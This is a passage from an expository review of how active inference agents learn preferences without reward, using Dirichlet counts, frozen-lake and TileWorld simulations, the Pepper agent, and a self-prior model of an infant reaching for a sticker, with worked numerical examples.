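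Human contraception is a better test, because the people using it know what the outcome will be. If they had inherited a preference only for offspring, sex would lose most of its appeal when they knew it could not produce any, but it evidently does not. We would expect this if selection had attached a preference to sex itself, as Rayo and Robson's argument suggests it would in animals that could not work out that sex leads to offspring. Similarly, people enjoy artificially sweetened drinks while knowing that the sweetness brings them no energy.

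Selection can revise such preferences, but only slowly. Even with the very large 1.2-fold advantage in the set-point example, a variant took ten generations to rise from 10 to 41 per cent. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the same change would take about 183 generations, or more than 4,500 years at 25 years per human generation. Sweeteners and modern contraceptives have been in wide use for only a few generations. Selection can act on the resulting mismatch only if people who inherit different preferences also have different numbers of children.

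## Learning preferences by counting outcomes

Natural selection is too slow to help an animal that meets a new food, and a robot has no ancestors to inherit preferences from. An agent could adapt much sooner by revising its preferences from its own experience. Sajid and colleagues argue that learning preferences is also practical because a modeller may know too little about a task to specify them, may be unable to tell different types of outcome apart, or may need preferences that vary over time. In the last part of their frozen-lake study, they let agents learn what to prefer without any reward signal. Each agent counts the outcomes it receives, and these counts become its preferences.

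### The counting rule

With $K$ possible outcomes, the preference is a categorical distribution, a list of probabilities $C_1, \dots, C_K$ that add up to 1. An agent that has to learn this list starts out unsure what the probabilities are. It represents its uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible list:

$$P(C_1,\dots,C_K) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} C_k^{\,c_k-1}$$

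The numbers $c_k$ are the Dirichlet counts, one for each outcome. If every count starts at 1, all the exponents are zero, so every list of probabilities is equally plausible.

When the agent observes outcome $j$, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by the probability of that outcome, $C_j$. This raises the exponent of $C_j$ by one and leaves the rest of the formula as it was, so the result is another Dirichlet distribution with one count increased. Learning from a whole episode therefore only requires addition:

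$$c \leftarrow c + \sum_{\tau} o_\tau$$

Here $o_\tau$ is a list with a 1 for the outcome observed at time $\tau$ and a 0 for every other outcome. To turn the counts into a preference, the agent divides each one by their total:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_k] = \frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Plans are scored by log probabilities, however, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of an average. An agent that takes its uncertainty into account uses the expected log probability:

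$$\mathbb{E}[\ln C_k] = \psi(c_k) - \psi\Big(\sum_j c_j\Big)$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. It is close to an ordinary logarithm for large counts but noticeably lower for small ones, so the agent penalises an outcome it has hardly ever seen more heavily than the normalised counts would suggest. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* uses the same formulas for the likelihood.

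The arithmetic is the same for likelihood and preference counts, but the counts affect the agent differently. If an agent falls into a hole and observes a negative score, adding a count to the likelihood makes it expect a negative score the next time it is there, whereas adding one to the preference makes it prefer negative scores.

Applying Bayes' rule to the preference also assumes that each outcome is a random draw from the agent's preferred distribution, because the update multiplies by $C_j$. This is reasonable for an agent that already has preferences and enough control to satisfy them, since its outcomes are then evidence of what it prefers. If an agent starts with no preferences, its outcomes depend on its surroundings and its exploration, but the update still counts them as evidence of a preference and so creates one.

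### One episode on the ice

On the frozen lake, an agent can observe a positive score at the Frisbee, a negative score in the hole and a neutral score everywhere else. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each and reaches the hole after three neutral observations. It cannot leave, so it observes a negative score for the remaining 12 of its 15 time steps. If it pools everything it has seen into a single tally, the episode has the following effect:

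| Outcome | Count before | Observations | Count after | Preferred probability | Log of that probability | Expected log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.056 | −2.89 | −3.44 |
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.222 | −1.50 | −1.61 |
| Negative | 1 | 12 | 13 | 0.722 | −0.33 | −0.34 |

The agent began with no preference between the hole and the Frisbee. After one episode, it preferred the negative score to the positive one by a factor of 13, or about 2.6 nats (ln 13). Using the expected log probability, the gap is 3.1 nats. The labels "positive" and "negative" don't affect this result because the rule treats all three outcomes alike. If the agent had reached the Frisbee instead, the same numbers would have appeared in the opposite rows.

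The agent uses the new preference to choose its next plan. Suppose it knows where both squares are and compares walking to the hole with walking to the Frisbee, each three moves away. Both plans begin with the same neutral observations, and neither would give the agent new information. Their scores differ by about 2.6 nats at each of 12 time steps, or 30.8 nats in total. A softmax over the scores makes the agent more than 23 trillion times as likely to choose the hole as the Frisbee.

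The starting counts determine how much a single episode can change the agent's preferences. If each had been 100 instead of 1, the same episode would have produced counts of 100, 103 and 112. The agent would favour the hole by only 0.11 nats per time step, and would choose it about four times as often as the Frisbee. The agent starts out indifferent in both cases, but with the higher counts it needs more experience to form a strong preference. The modeller still has to choose the starting counts and decide which outcomes the agent can tell apart.

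### Separate counts for each time step

The published model keeps a separate set of counts for each time step instead of pooling its observations, so the agent learns what it prefers at step 1, at step 2 and so on. After the same episode, the neutral count has risen from 1 to 2 at each of the first three steps, and so has the negative count at each of the other twelve.

Learning is therefore slower. At each step from the fourth onwards, the agent now favours the hole over the Frisbee by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with 2.6 nats under the pooled tally. Over 12 steps the difference still adds up to 8.3 nats, so the agent is 4,096 times as likely to choose the hole as the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues' hand-written preferences separated the two by a similar amount, 8 nats, but that gap applied to each observation, while the 8.3 nats here build up over most of an episode.

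The agent also acquires a preference about timing. Suppose it had wandered at first and fallen into the hole at step 8. With separate counts for each step, it would prefer a neutral score at steps 4 to 7. Going straight to the hole the next time would be 0.69 nats worse at each of those steps, or 2.8 nats worse in total, so the agent would do better to delay and arrive at step 8 again. With counts pooled across steps, the same episode would give 1 for positive, 8 for neutral and 9 for negative. The agent would then slightly prefer the hole to plain ice at every step, and would go there directly.

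Whether a preference for arriving on time is useful depends on the task. In *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, Smith, Friston and Whyte also give preferences a separate column for each time step. In their task, a win at the third step has half the utility of a win at the second, to give the agent a reason to act early. They set these values by hand and keep them fixed while the agent learns other parts of its model. An agent that learns its columns from experience may learn to prefer timings that nobody intended, including delays caused by its own early confusion.

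### Exploring without a preference

The frozen-lake agent starts in one corner of the nine-square grid. The hole and the Frisbee are in the middle squares of the two edges that do not touch that corner. The agent observes both its position and its score. To find out what learning adds, Sajid and colleagues needed agents that had flat preferences and could not learn new ones.

They ran such agents in two set-ups, where reaching the Frisbee earns 100 and anything else earns nothing. In one, with 200 runs of 500 episodes each, the agents averaged 50.03 when the Frisbee stayed in one place and 50.22 when it sometimes swapped places with the hole. In the other, the comparison of different preferences described earlier, they averaged 44. These agents therefore reached the Frisbee in about half of their episodes.

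Sajid and colleagues explain that this behaviour is sensible for an agent that only seeks information, because finding either the hole or the Frisbee reveals where the other is. Once the agent knows where both are, it has nothing left to find out, and its behaviour gradually loses its purpose. When the hole and the Frisbee first swapped places, the success rate of agents that preferred the Frisbee fell to zero and recovered an episode later, while the indifferent agents still found it half the time.

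Agents that could learn the likelihood but not their preferences behaved differently. Sajid and colleagues gave every entry in the likelihood a starting count of 5 and ran this set-up 15 times. In the first episode they show, the agent moved along one edge, turned the corner and reached an absorbing square without visiting any square twice. Over the next four episodes, it kept taking routes that did not overlap with earlier ones. An agent choosing its moves at random would often have retraced its steps.

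This exploration comes from another part of expected free energy called novelty, the information a plan is expected to give about the model's own parameters. Novelty is largest where counts are small. One of the scripts by Smith and colleagues calculates it for a plan under three sets of likelihood counts that imply the same probabilities but differ in size. The smallest counts give a novelty of about 0.5 nats. Multiplying every count by ten reduces it to 0.05, and multiplying by ten again reduces it to 0.005. An agent that learns only the likelihood therefore has less and less reason to choose one place over another as it learns, and its discoveries don't give it a reason to stay anywhere.

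### Hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers

Sajid and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that agents learned their preferences while the likelihood stayed fixed. They ran 10 simulations for each of two cases. In one, the agent found the hole first, fell in repeatedly and learned to prefer it. In the other, it kept reaching the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. In both, the counts show a strict preference for the familiar outcome at the fourth time step, the earliest the agent can reach it.

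They describe the agent as observing its own behaviour and concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". This fits the mathematics, because the rule treats outcomes as evidence about what the agent prefers. But on the first visit the agent had no preference yet. It had reason to visit one of the two squares but no reason to pick either over the other, so the preference it learned depended on how the tie was broken.

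An agent that spent one episode in the hole and one at the Frisbee would end up with the same counts in either order. The first episode matters because the agent consults the counts before it acts again, so it may never reach the other location. The frozen lake example is too limited to show how this feedback works in general or what might restrain it.

Learning to prefer the hole is different from forming a habit of going there, which active inference models separately. In *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation*, the agent counts how many times it has carried out each plan, and those counts make it more likely to repeat the plan. After a swap, a habit of moving right, right and down would still take the agent to the same square, whatever was now there, whereas an agent that preferred the hole and knew about the swap would take a different route.

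Sajid and colleagues swapped the squares only for agents that could not learn preferences. They kept one arrangement throughout preference learning, so an agent with a habit would take the same routes as the ones they show. The evidence that these agents acquired a preference comes from the counts inside the model, which an experimenter could not inspect in an animal. Swapping the squares after learning would have tested for a preference through behaviour, and the simulation already included everything needed to do this.

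The result also depends on the agent being unable to leave the hole in this lake. An outcome's share of the tally depends on how long it lasts as well as how often the agent reaches it, so the hole dominates. If the agent could climb out after one step and spent the rest of the episode on plain ice, it would make 14 neutral observations and one negative one. Its pooled counts would be 1 for positive, 15 for neutral and 2 for negative, and it would favour plain ice over the hole by 2.0 nats. The same rule would then produce an agent that stays on the ice and seeks neither the hole nor the Frisbee.

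### Learning the world and the preference together

Sajid and colleagues also simulated the last set-up 10 times, this time letting the agent learn the likelihood and its preferences at the same time. Every square was attractive at first because the agent had something to learn from visiting it. As its counts grew, the agent became surer of what it would find and of what it preferred, and it stopped exploring. After five trials it went straight to the hole.

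The learned preference again changed over time, with neutral scores for the first three time steps and a preference for the absorbing square after that. One sentence in the paper calls that square the goal, but the surrounding text describes an agent that hides in holes. "Simulated 10 times" could also mean either ten separate agents or ten successive episodes of one agent. Ten agents that all became hole-seekers would suggest a bias towards the hole, while ten episodes of one agent would show only that a single history can end that way.

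Exploring for longer lets an agent sample both squares before it settles, but the counting rule limits how much this protects it from committing too early. Suppose that in five exploratory episodes the agent enters the hole three times and reaches the Frisbee twice, arriving at the fourth step each time. From that step on, its counts are 4 for negative and 3 for positive. The difference is only 0.29 nats per time step, but over 12 steps it makes the hole about 32 times as likely as the Frisbee. The agent's choice therefore still depends on one extra visit, even though it knows both squares well by then.

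Sajid and colleagues describe their simulations as "purely an illustration of the conceptual premises". Their comparisons of fixed preferences covered hundreds of runs and reported confidence intervals, but for preference learning they show only single trajectories and tallies for an agent in a world of nine squares. These results show that the rule works as described, and that agents with identical starting preferences can come to prefer opposite things. They don't show how often each preference would arise if agents explored freely, or what would happen in a world with more than two places to get stuck. In 2025, Torresan and colleagues, working in a similar setting, still listed learning preferences through a Dirichlet prior as future work.

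### Whether a hole-seeking agent has succeeded

Sajid and colleagues reject the usual standard for this task, by which an agent that heads for the hole has failed completely. A designer who sets a reward function has decided what the agent should achieve, and would not want it to develop "ulterior motives". In active inference, they argue, the ultimate goal is to "maintain a coherent phenotype and persist over time", so an agent succeeds if it can learn a consistent set of behaviours and keep to it. The hole-seeking agent does this as well as the one that fetches the Frisbee.

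This definition follows from the idea that preferences describe the kind of creature an agent is. It is also an answer to the objection that preferences only redescribe behaviour, because the history in the agent's tally precedes its present choices and explains them. The counting agents use this record of past outcomes to plan, unlike the insects that survived a frost in crevices.

Sajid and colleagues connect consistency with survival by saying that an agent learns to prefer outcomes it can achieve, and that these outcomes "underwrite the agent's viability" because they are achievable. The simulation cannot test this claim, because nothing in it can harm the agent. An episode lasts 15 time steps whether the agent spends them on the ice or in the hole, and the agent starts the next one in the same condition either way. Every agent is therefore certain to persist, and consistency is the only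 part of the definition that an agent could fail to meet.

Outside the simulation, consistent behaviour may not help an animal survive. A real animal that fell through the ice would probably not live to record 12 observations of being in the water, so immediately fatal outcomes would add little to its counts. Slow harm could add much more. An animal with an infected wound observes pain at every moment for weeks, and a rule that counts each observation would strengthen its preference for pain each time, so its behaviour could become more consistent as its health declined.

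Consistency also gives no way to rank the two agents. If the lake were cold enough to matter, most people would say the Frisbee-seeker was doing better, but they would be using a standard that isn't in the tally. A modeller could add that standard by giving the agent a body temperature with a fixed set point and letting it learn only its preferences over scores. The cold would then count against the hole at every time step, no matter how often the agent had been there. In the simplest case, with a preference of 0.69 nats per step for the hole after one episode, a penalty of 1 nat per step for being cold would send the agent to the Frisbee.

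## Learned preferences in agents with images and touch

The agents that Sajid and colleagues simulated on the frozen lake could distinguish nine squares and three scores, all of which the modellers had listed in advance. A robot with a camera has no such list and may never receive exactly the same picture twice, so if it counted whole pictures, nearly every count would be one or zero. Two systems use neural networks to address this problem. Pepper sorts images into categories and counts how often each category occurs, while the self-prior estimates how typical a new sensation is of the agent's past sensations.

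### From images to preferences in Pepper

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), Sajid, Tigas and colleagues built Pepper on DreamerV2, a reinforcement-learning program that predicts which images will follow from its actions. Pepper keeps the part that makes predictions but replaces the part that learns actions from reward with planning based on expected free energy.

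The agent first learns a model of its world by minimising variational free energy. A recurrent network condenses past images and actions into a running memory and uses it to predict the latent state, a set of categories that represents the agent's current situation. A second network revises the prediction using the current image. Other networks translate the latent state back into an image and a "reward" category, which is only a label for the kind of tile the agent is on.

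Sajid and colleagues then freeze the networks, so only the preferences can change. One version of the agent learns preferences over latent states, and another over reward categories. Both start with a count of 1 for every category. At each step, the planner predicts the outcomes of a batch of random action sequences, up to 15 steps ahead, and picks the sequence with the lowest expected free energy. When the episode ends, the agent updates its counts by the same rule as on the nine-square lake, except that it multiplies each observation by a learning rate, $\alpha$, before adding it. For latent states, the published algorithm counts the recurrent network's prediction before the current image corrects it.

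To score a plan, the agent draws a preference distribution from the Dirichlet distribution defined by its counts, a method called Thompson sampling. If four categories each have a count of 1, one draw may put most of the probability on the first category and the next may put most of it on the third. If one category has a count of 100 and the others still have 1, more than 99 draws in 100 give that category over 90 per cent of the probability. The agent's preferences therefore fluctuate at first and settle as the counts grow.

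### Exploring and settling on a larger lake

The new FrozenLake is a grid of 16 by 16 squares. In the original game, an agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal and −0.25 in a hole. Sajid and colleagues removed these rewards and added a sub-goal tile, so the agent could recognise four kinds of tile but had no reason to prefer any of them. In each condition, ten agents played 50 episodes of 50 steps.

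The conditions differed in volatility, or how often the map changed. At 0 per cent it stayed the same. At 25, 50 and 75 per cent it changed every 40, 20 and 10 steps respectively, and at 100 per cent it changed at every step. An episode contained one change at 25 per cent, two at 50, four at 75 and about fifty at 100, so the percentages are only labels, and the last increase in volatility was far larger than the others.

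To measure exploration, Sajid and colleagues compared an agent's routes in different episodes using the Hausdorff distance. For each position on route $A$, one finds the nearest position on route $B$, and then takes the largest of these distances:

$$h(A,B) = \max_{a \in A}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\|a-b\|$$

If an agent walks three squares east from a corner in one episode and three squares north from the same corner in the next, it scores 3. If it repeats the first walk exactly, it scores 0. Sajid and colleagues interpret high scores as exploration and low scores as preference satisfaction, since an agent that has settled on a preference keeps going back to the same places.

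Among agents that learned preferences over latent states, exploration followed an inverted U as the lake became more volatile. In the static lake, the agents stayed in a small patch. Each episode there added to the same few counts, which gave them a stronger reason to stay. Exploration was highest at 50 per cent volatility, where the agents took long routes away from their starting points. It fell again at 100 per cent, where they had learned to prefer two places and went straight to the closer one, however the map changed.

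Some of the rise may come from the design of the test. The agent always started from the same square in the static lake, but from a different square each time in the volatile lakes. An agent that never moved would score 0 in the static lake, but in a volatile lake it would score 8 if its next starting square were eight squares away. Learned preferences can't account for the whole rise, because agents that could not learn them also explored more when the map began to change. The changes gave those agents more uncertainty to resolve.

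Starting positions also varied at 100 per cent, so they do not explain the fall there. Sajid and colleagues compare this condition to a "noisy television", a known problem for curious agents, which may keep watching random static because they can never predict it. The Pepper agents ignored the noise. Their estimates of the latent state varied more with the current image than without it, and Sajid and colleagues suggest that this variation made the agents switch back from exploring to satisfying their preferences.

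The counting rule may have helped, because a tally of the steadier predictions could keep growing while the images were chaotic. But the networks had trained only on maps that changed every five steps, not at every step. The agents may have gone to the same places partly because their model could not track the faster changes.

Agents that learned preferences over reward categories became confident in every condition. Some preferred sub-goal tiles to neutral ones, but neutral tiles covered much of the map, so they tended to collect the most counts. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, an agent that observed 44 neutral tiles, three sub-goals and three goals in its first episode would prefer a neutral tile about 11 times as strongly as a goal. Sajid and colleagues conclude that agents need a rich set of categories to develop distinct ways of behaving. In FrozenLake, the reward had four categories,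 compared with 64 for the latent state.

A 2022 chapter, *Active inference preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, reports the same contrast between static and volatile lakes, again with a fixed world model and no reward. It also claims that agents can learn context-dependent preferences, such as wearing a raincoat in the rain but taking it off indoors. Someone who does this has both preferences at once and switches between them. The 2021 experiments showed something weaker, because each agent kept a single tally and the preferences differed between agents that had lived in different lakes. To behave like the person with the raincoat, an agent would need a separate tally for each context and a way to infer which context it was in.

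### Agents that looked at grey walls

Sajid and colleagues also tested Pepper in TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. The agent received 32-by-32-pixel colour images and a number for the tile it was on (1 for red, 2 for green). In the volatile version, the floor alternated between its original pattern and a random one every ten steps. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and the agents again had 50 episodes to learn preferences. The paper's settings list three agents for this test, although a caption refers to ten seeds.

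The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and an agent that started an episode next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues measured this preference by how much of each image was red, green or grey. They attribute it to three causes: counts for grey walls built up quickly, the room had few distinct states, and the agents' models accurately predicted what they would see next.

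These causes would strengthen one another. The floor kept changing but the walls did not, so the same few categories would gain counts every time a wall filled the image. An accurate model then predicted that standing still would bring more of the same observations. Better prediction made the agent more passive in this case, because an agent with a poor model might have moved away from the wall by mistake.

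The same behaviour is harder to explain in agents that learned preferences over reward categories. Their categories described the floor but not the walls, so they could not have preferred the sight of a wall as such. They might have preferred the colour of the tile they were standing on and faced the wall because they had no reason to move. A record of which way an agent looks is not enough to distinguish this from a preference for grey.

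The result is a mild form of the dark-room problem. Friston's answer to that problem works only for agents that already expect something more varied than a wall. A Pepper agent starts with flat preferences, so a blank wall is initially no worse than any other view, and each episode spent facing one strengthens the agent's preference for it.

An engineer who wanted the agent to explore the room would have no simple way to correct it. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that removing the reward also removed the "only clear communication channel" through which a designer can set goals. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent's behaviour, as in self-driving vehicles, unless the agent has first learned precise preferences under supervision. They also warn that a poor world model could produce preferences that don't match what the agent observes.

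### Removing old counts

One possible remedy is to let the agent forget. In another test on the 16-by-16 lake, Sajid and colleagues gave five agents a preference window of five episodes, after which new counts replaced the old ones. They call this a sliding window, which would always keep the latest five episodes, but their settings list a reset every five episodes. They attribute sudden rises in the entropy of the preferences to overwriting, and these rises look more like the effect of a reset than of a sliding window.

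The preferences no longer hardened. In the static lake, one agent gradually lost its preference for latent category 24 and acquired one for category 11. Exploration also stopped following an inverted U and instead tended to rise slightly as volatility increased. Sajid and colleagues describe these agents as consistently exploratory.

Forgetting limits how long a preference lasts more than how strong it can become. Suppose an agent stays in one place, and each step adds one count to the same one of 64 categories. After 50 episodes with a permanent tally, that category has a count of 2,501 and the agent prefers it to any other by 7.8 nats. If the tally keeps only the last five episodes, the count is 251 and the gap is still 5.5 nats. An agent that forgets could therefore still have a strong reason to stay facing a wall, although it would lose that preference sooner if something moved it away.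 It would also lose any useful preference learned more than five episodes earlier.

### A preference for familiar sensations

Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) asked, in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, how infants come to act on goals that nobody has set for them. They based their experiment on a 1986 study in which a researcher placed a silent toy on a blind infant's body and observed whether the infant reached for it. Their simulated infant instead has a sticker on its left arm that it can reach with its right hand.

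They divide each observation into two parts. The extrinsic part, $o^E$, contains what the agent must keep within bounds to survive, such as blood sugar, and has a fixed preference. The intrinsic part, $o^I$, contains sensations that can vary without threatening the agent's essential functions, such as a pattern of touch on the arm. Its preference is the self-prior, a probability distribution that the agent learns from its own past sensations. Kim and colleagues assume that the two parts are independent, so their log preferences add:

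$$G \approx -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde{p}(o^E)\big]}_{\text{fixed preference}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde{p}(o^I)\big]}_{\text{self-prior}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[q(s|o)\,\|\,q(s)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} - \mathcal{H}'$$

The last term, $\mathcal{H}'$, is the entropy of the agent's actions and favours varied ones. The self-prior term penalises sensations that have been rare in the agent's experience, so the agent acts to make its sensations more typical.

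Because the terms are added together, the penalty for unfamiliar sensations can outweigh the fixed preference. A cold infant might gain 3 nats by accepting a blanket with an unfamiliar texture. It would accept the blanket if the texture's penalty were 2 nats, but refuse it and stay cold if the penalty were 5. The formula sets no upper limit on this penalty, so a modeller would have to make the fixed preference strong enough to outweigh it in situations that threaten survival. Kim and colleagues left the fixed preference out of both experiments to isolate the effect of the self-prior, so they did not test how the two interact.

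### Reaching for a sticker

In the discrete version, the right hand can be in any of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. The left arm has touch sensors at positions 1, 2 and 3, each either on or off. That makes eight patterns of touch and, combined with the five hand positions, 40 possible observations. At each step, the agent moves its hand left or right or keeps it still, and it compares all 81 sequences of four such actions. Kim and colleagues gave it a perfect model of how its actions and sensations are related, so it had no information to gain and curiosity could not explain its behaviour.

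At first all 40 observations had the same preferred probability, and the agent ignored a sticker on its arm. Then, with no sticker on the arm, it moved its hand at random for 10,000 steps and recorded how often each observation occurred. It felt a single touch whenever its hand was over a sensor, and nothing when its hand was off the arm.

After this, a sticker at position 1 made the agent feel a touch there while its hand was at position 4, a sensation it had never had before. Moving the hand to the sticker would merge the two touches into one at the hand's position, which was a familiar observation. The agent moved its hand to position 1, and when the sticker moved to position 3, the hand followed.

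A simple tally shows how strong this incentive could be. If each of the 40 observations started with a count of 1 and the agent divided 10,000 steps equally among the five hand positions, each familiar observation would end with a count of 2,001. Its penalty would be 1.6 nats, compared with 9.2 for an observation the agent had never had. From position 4, the hand needs three moves to reach a sticker at position 1. In a four-step plan to reach it, the first two steps would be unfamiliar, because the agent would feel its hand and the sticker in separate places, and the last two would be familiar. The total penalty would be 21.7 nats, compared with 36.9 for keeping the hand still, which would give four unfamiliar observations. A softmax would make reaching about four million times as likely as staying still.

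Kim and colleagues then left the sticker at position 3 while the agent made another 20,000 random movements. Constant touch at position 3 became familiar, and the agent stopped reaching for a sticker there, although it still reached for one at position 1. Its body and its model of the world had not changed, so the new experience must have changed its preference.

The continuous version replaces the table with neural networks. The left forearm has an 80-by-30 grid of touch sensors, and the agent controls its right shoulder, right elbow and the height of its hand. A recurrent network similar to Pepper's learns to predict sensations. Another network, called a normalising flow, learns the self-prior by transforming a simple distribution into a complicated one whose density it can calculate at any point. It trains on stored observations $\mathcal{D}$ by adjusting its parameters $\xi$ to give them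 a high density:

$$\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\ln \tilde{p}_{\xi}(o)\big]$$

The agent can remove the sticker by keeping its hand on it for ten steps in a row. It reached for stickers on its arm and kept touching them until they came off. Kim and colleagues averaged the results of 64 runs, using eight trained models in eight environments each. Expected free energy fell as the hand reached the sticker and was lowest once the sticker had gone. Before then, the agent sometimes took actions that briefly raised it, when the touch of its own hand added to the touch of the sticker.

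The reaching also shows that the agent had learned more than a set of touch patterns. A sticker and a fingertip can both produce a single point of touch, so touch alone might not have distinguished them. The agent had to combine touch with the position of its arm to detect that it was being touched somewhere its hand was not. Kim and colleagues compare this knowledge to a body schema, the sense of one's own body that guides movement.

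In a later version, a Transformer learns the self-prior, and the simulated infant has vision and a sense of position but no touch. The infant removed a sticker from its own face, which it could see only in a mirror, in about 70 per cent of cases. Researchers often treat passing this mirror test as a sign of self-awareness, but here a preference for familiar sensations was enough to produce the behaviour.

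### Who chooses the experience

Pepper and the self-prior both turn past experience into preferences without a reward, but the simulations gave their agents very different experience.

| | Pepper | Self-prior |
|---|---|---|
| What the preference covers | Latent states or reward categories | Touch and arm position together |
| How the agent learns it | Dirichlet counts, updated after each episode | Frequencies in the discrete version, a neural density in the continuous one |
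| Behaviour that supplies the experience | The agent's own plans, guided by its current preferences | Random movement in the discrete version, an equal mix of random and planned episodes in the continuous one |
| Fixed preference for survival | None | In the formula, but not in the experiments |
| Effect of new experience | Adds to old counts, or replaces them in the five-episode test | Gradually shifts the preference in the discrete version |

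A Pepper agent that faces a wall strengthens its preference for the wall, which keeps it there. The discrete sticker agent could not get into this loop because it moved at random while it learned, so its preferences did not affect what it experienced.

In the continuous version, Kim and colleagues limited the loop by choosing the training data. The network that predicts sensations learned from all episodes, half of which included a sticker. The self-prior learned from a selection in which only about 5 per cent of episodes had one. If the self-prior had also learned from the even mix, sensations with a sticker would have been ten times as common in its data. The average difference in log preference between sensations with and without a sticker would have shrunk by about 2.9 nats, and the agent would have had less reason to reach.

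The choice is reasonable, since infants seldom have stickers on their arms, but it complicates the claim that the agent sets its own goals. Kim and colleagues follow an earlier classification in which a motivation is intrinsic if the agent determines the standard. A robot that keeps its battery at 50 per cent because an engineer chose that figure is extrinsically motivated, even if it monitors the battery itself. By this definition the self-prior is intrinsic, because no one specified a preference for bare arms. But the researchers largely determined that preference by deciding how often the agent would learn from bare arms.

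They acknowledge that fixing the proportion at 5 per cent prevented them from studying how the self-prior changes as stickers become more common. They also note that the self-prior is learned separately from the rest of the model. The agent uses it to minimise expected free energy, but does not acquire it by minimising variational free energy. They suggest that a slower, higher level of the model could bring the two together, or that in a brain a separate memory system such as the hippocampus might learn the self-prior.

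Kim and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and speculate that a very high rate could make an agent react compulsively to small changes, while a very low one could make it indifferent to new stimuli. Their discrete experiment suggests that a high rate might also make an agent react less, because it would get used to a sticker sooner and stop reaching for it.

Getting used to a sticker is harmless, but an agent whose self-prior covered pain would also get used to a splinter, like the wounded animal under the counting rule. Pepper has no fixed preference to counteract this. The self-prior's formula includes one, but it protects the agent only if the modeller has put pain in the extrinsic part of the observation. To test this, an experimenter could restore the fixed preference, leave a painful object on the arm for 20,000 steps, and see whether the agent still tries to remove it.

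## Preferences supplied by designers, demonstrators and communities

Kim and colleagues shaped their simulated infant's preferences by choosing how often it learned from a bare arm. Most modellers write the preferences directly. Torresan and colleagues note that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so somebody has to specify it in advance. An agent can also take its preferences from an expert whose behaviour it observes, or from the people it lives among.

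### Setting a preference by hand

A modeller can give the agent an example of success. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe preferences that consist of snapshots of the environment in the desired state. Because camera images are hard to match, some roboticists use the agent's model to infer the hidden state behind the snapshot and put the preference on that state.

Other modellers borrow a reward function from reinforcement learning and use the rewards as utilities, which the softmax function turns into preferred probabilities. The designer still has to choose the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the best plan for an ordinary reward maximiser, but it makes an active inference agent much less willing to give up reward for information. In the agent's preferences, an outcome with an original reward of 1 goes from being 2.7 times as probable as one with a reward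 of 0 to about 22,000 times as probable. Mazzaglia and colleagues add that the method works well only in carefully engineered environments, because reward functions are not naturally available.

### Hard and soft goals on a nine-square grid

Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of writing a preference for the same task. The agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid with no obstacles and has to reach the bottom right corner. It always knows which square it is on, but it has to learn where its moves lead and keeps no record of its past moves. An episode lasts five time steps, which allows four moves. Of the 256 possible four-move sequences, six end at the goal.

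A hard goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one square. A soft goal spreads it over several squares according to their distance from the target. With "goal shaping", the agent has a separate preference for each time step, and together these mark out a route. Without goal shaping, the agent has a single preference for the final square and applies it at every step. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

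| Preference | How often the agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after episode 17 |
| Hard, without intermediate goals | A drop around episode 50, then at least 60 per cent of agents in most episodes |
| Soft, without intermediate goals | A deeper drop around episode 50, then at least 60 per cent of agents in most episodes |

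Without intermediate goals, agents with soft goals were at the final square 15 per cent of the time, and agents with hard goals were there 14.2 per cent of the time. These figures appear to be shares of time steps. If so, the highest possible score is 20 per cent, because an agent can be at the goal only on the last of its five steps. Agents with soft goals would then have succeeded in about 75 per cent of episodes, and agents with hard goals in about 71 per cent. With ten agents of each kind, such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

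The agents with intermediate goals succeeded but learned less about the grid. They settled on one of the six routes, whereas the others eventually found all six and learned more about where each move leads. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this wider knowledge would help if a route were blocked, but they did not block one to test this.

The agents without intermediate goals also made mistakes because of how risk compares distributions. Suppose a hard goal gives the final square a preferred probability of 0.992 and each of the other eight squares 0.001. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on its fourth move first spends three steps on other squares, at 6.9 nats each, so its total risk is 20.7 nats. If the agent does not know where an untried plan leads, it may give all nine squares the same probability at every step. The risk is then 3.9 nats per step, or 15.8 over four steps. The untried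 plan therefore has the lower risk, even if it leads nowhere near the goal.

Torresan and colleagues found this pattern in their agents and point out that it gives them an extra incentive to explore, since trying such a plan shows them where it leads. The agents still succeeded in most episodes because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, rather than just following the highest-scoring plan. Hard intermediate goals removed the problem, because a plan that follows the marked route matches the preference at every step.

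Torresan and colleagues regard writing a preference as effectively the same as designing a reward function, and intermediate goals as the counterpart of reward shaping in reinforcement learning. A designer must already know a good route to write these intermediate goals. Someone who can perform a task but cannot write down the steps may find it easier to demonstrate it to the agent.

### Expectations taught in a controlled environment

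In an early example of such teaching, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) asked in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* whether an agent could learn to control its movements without reward. They specified good behaviour as a probability distribution over desired states.

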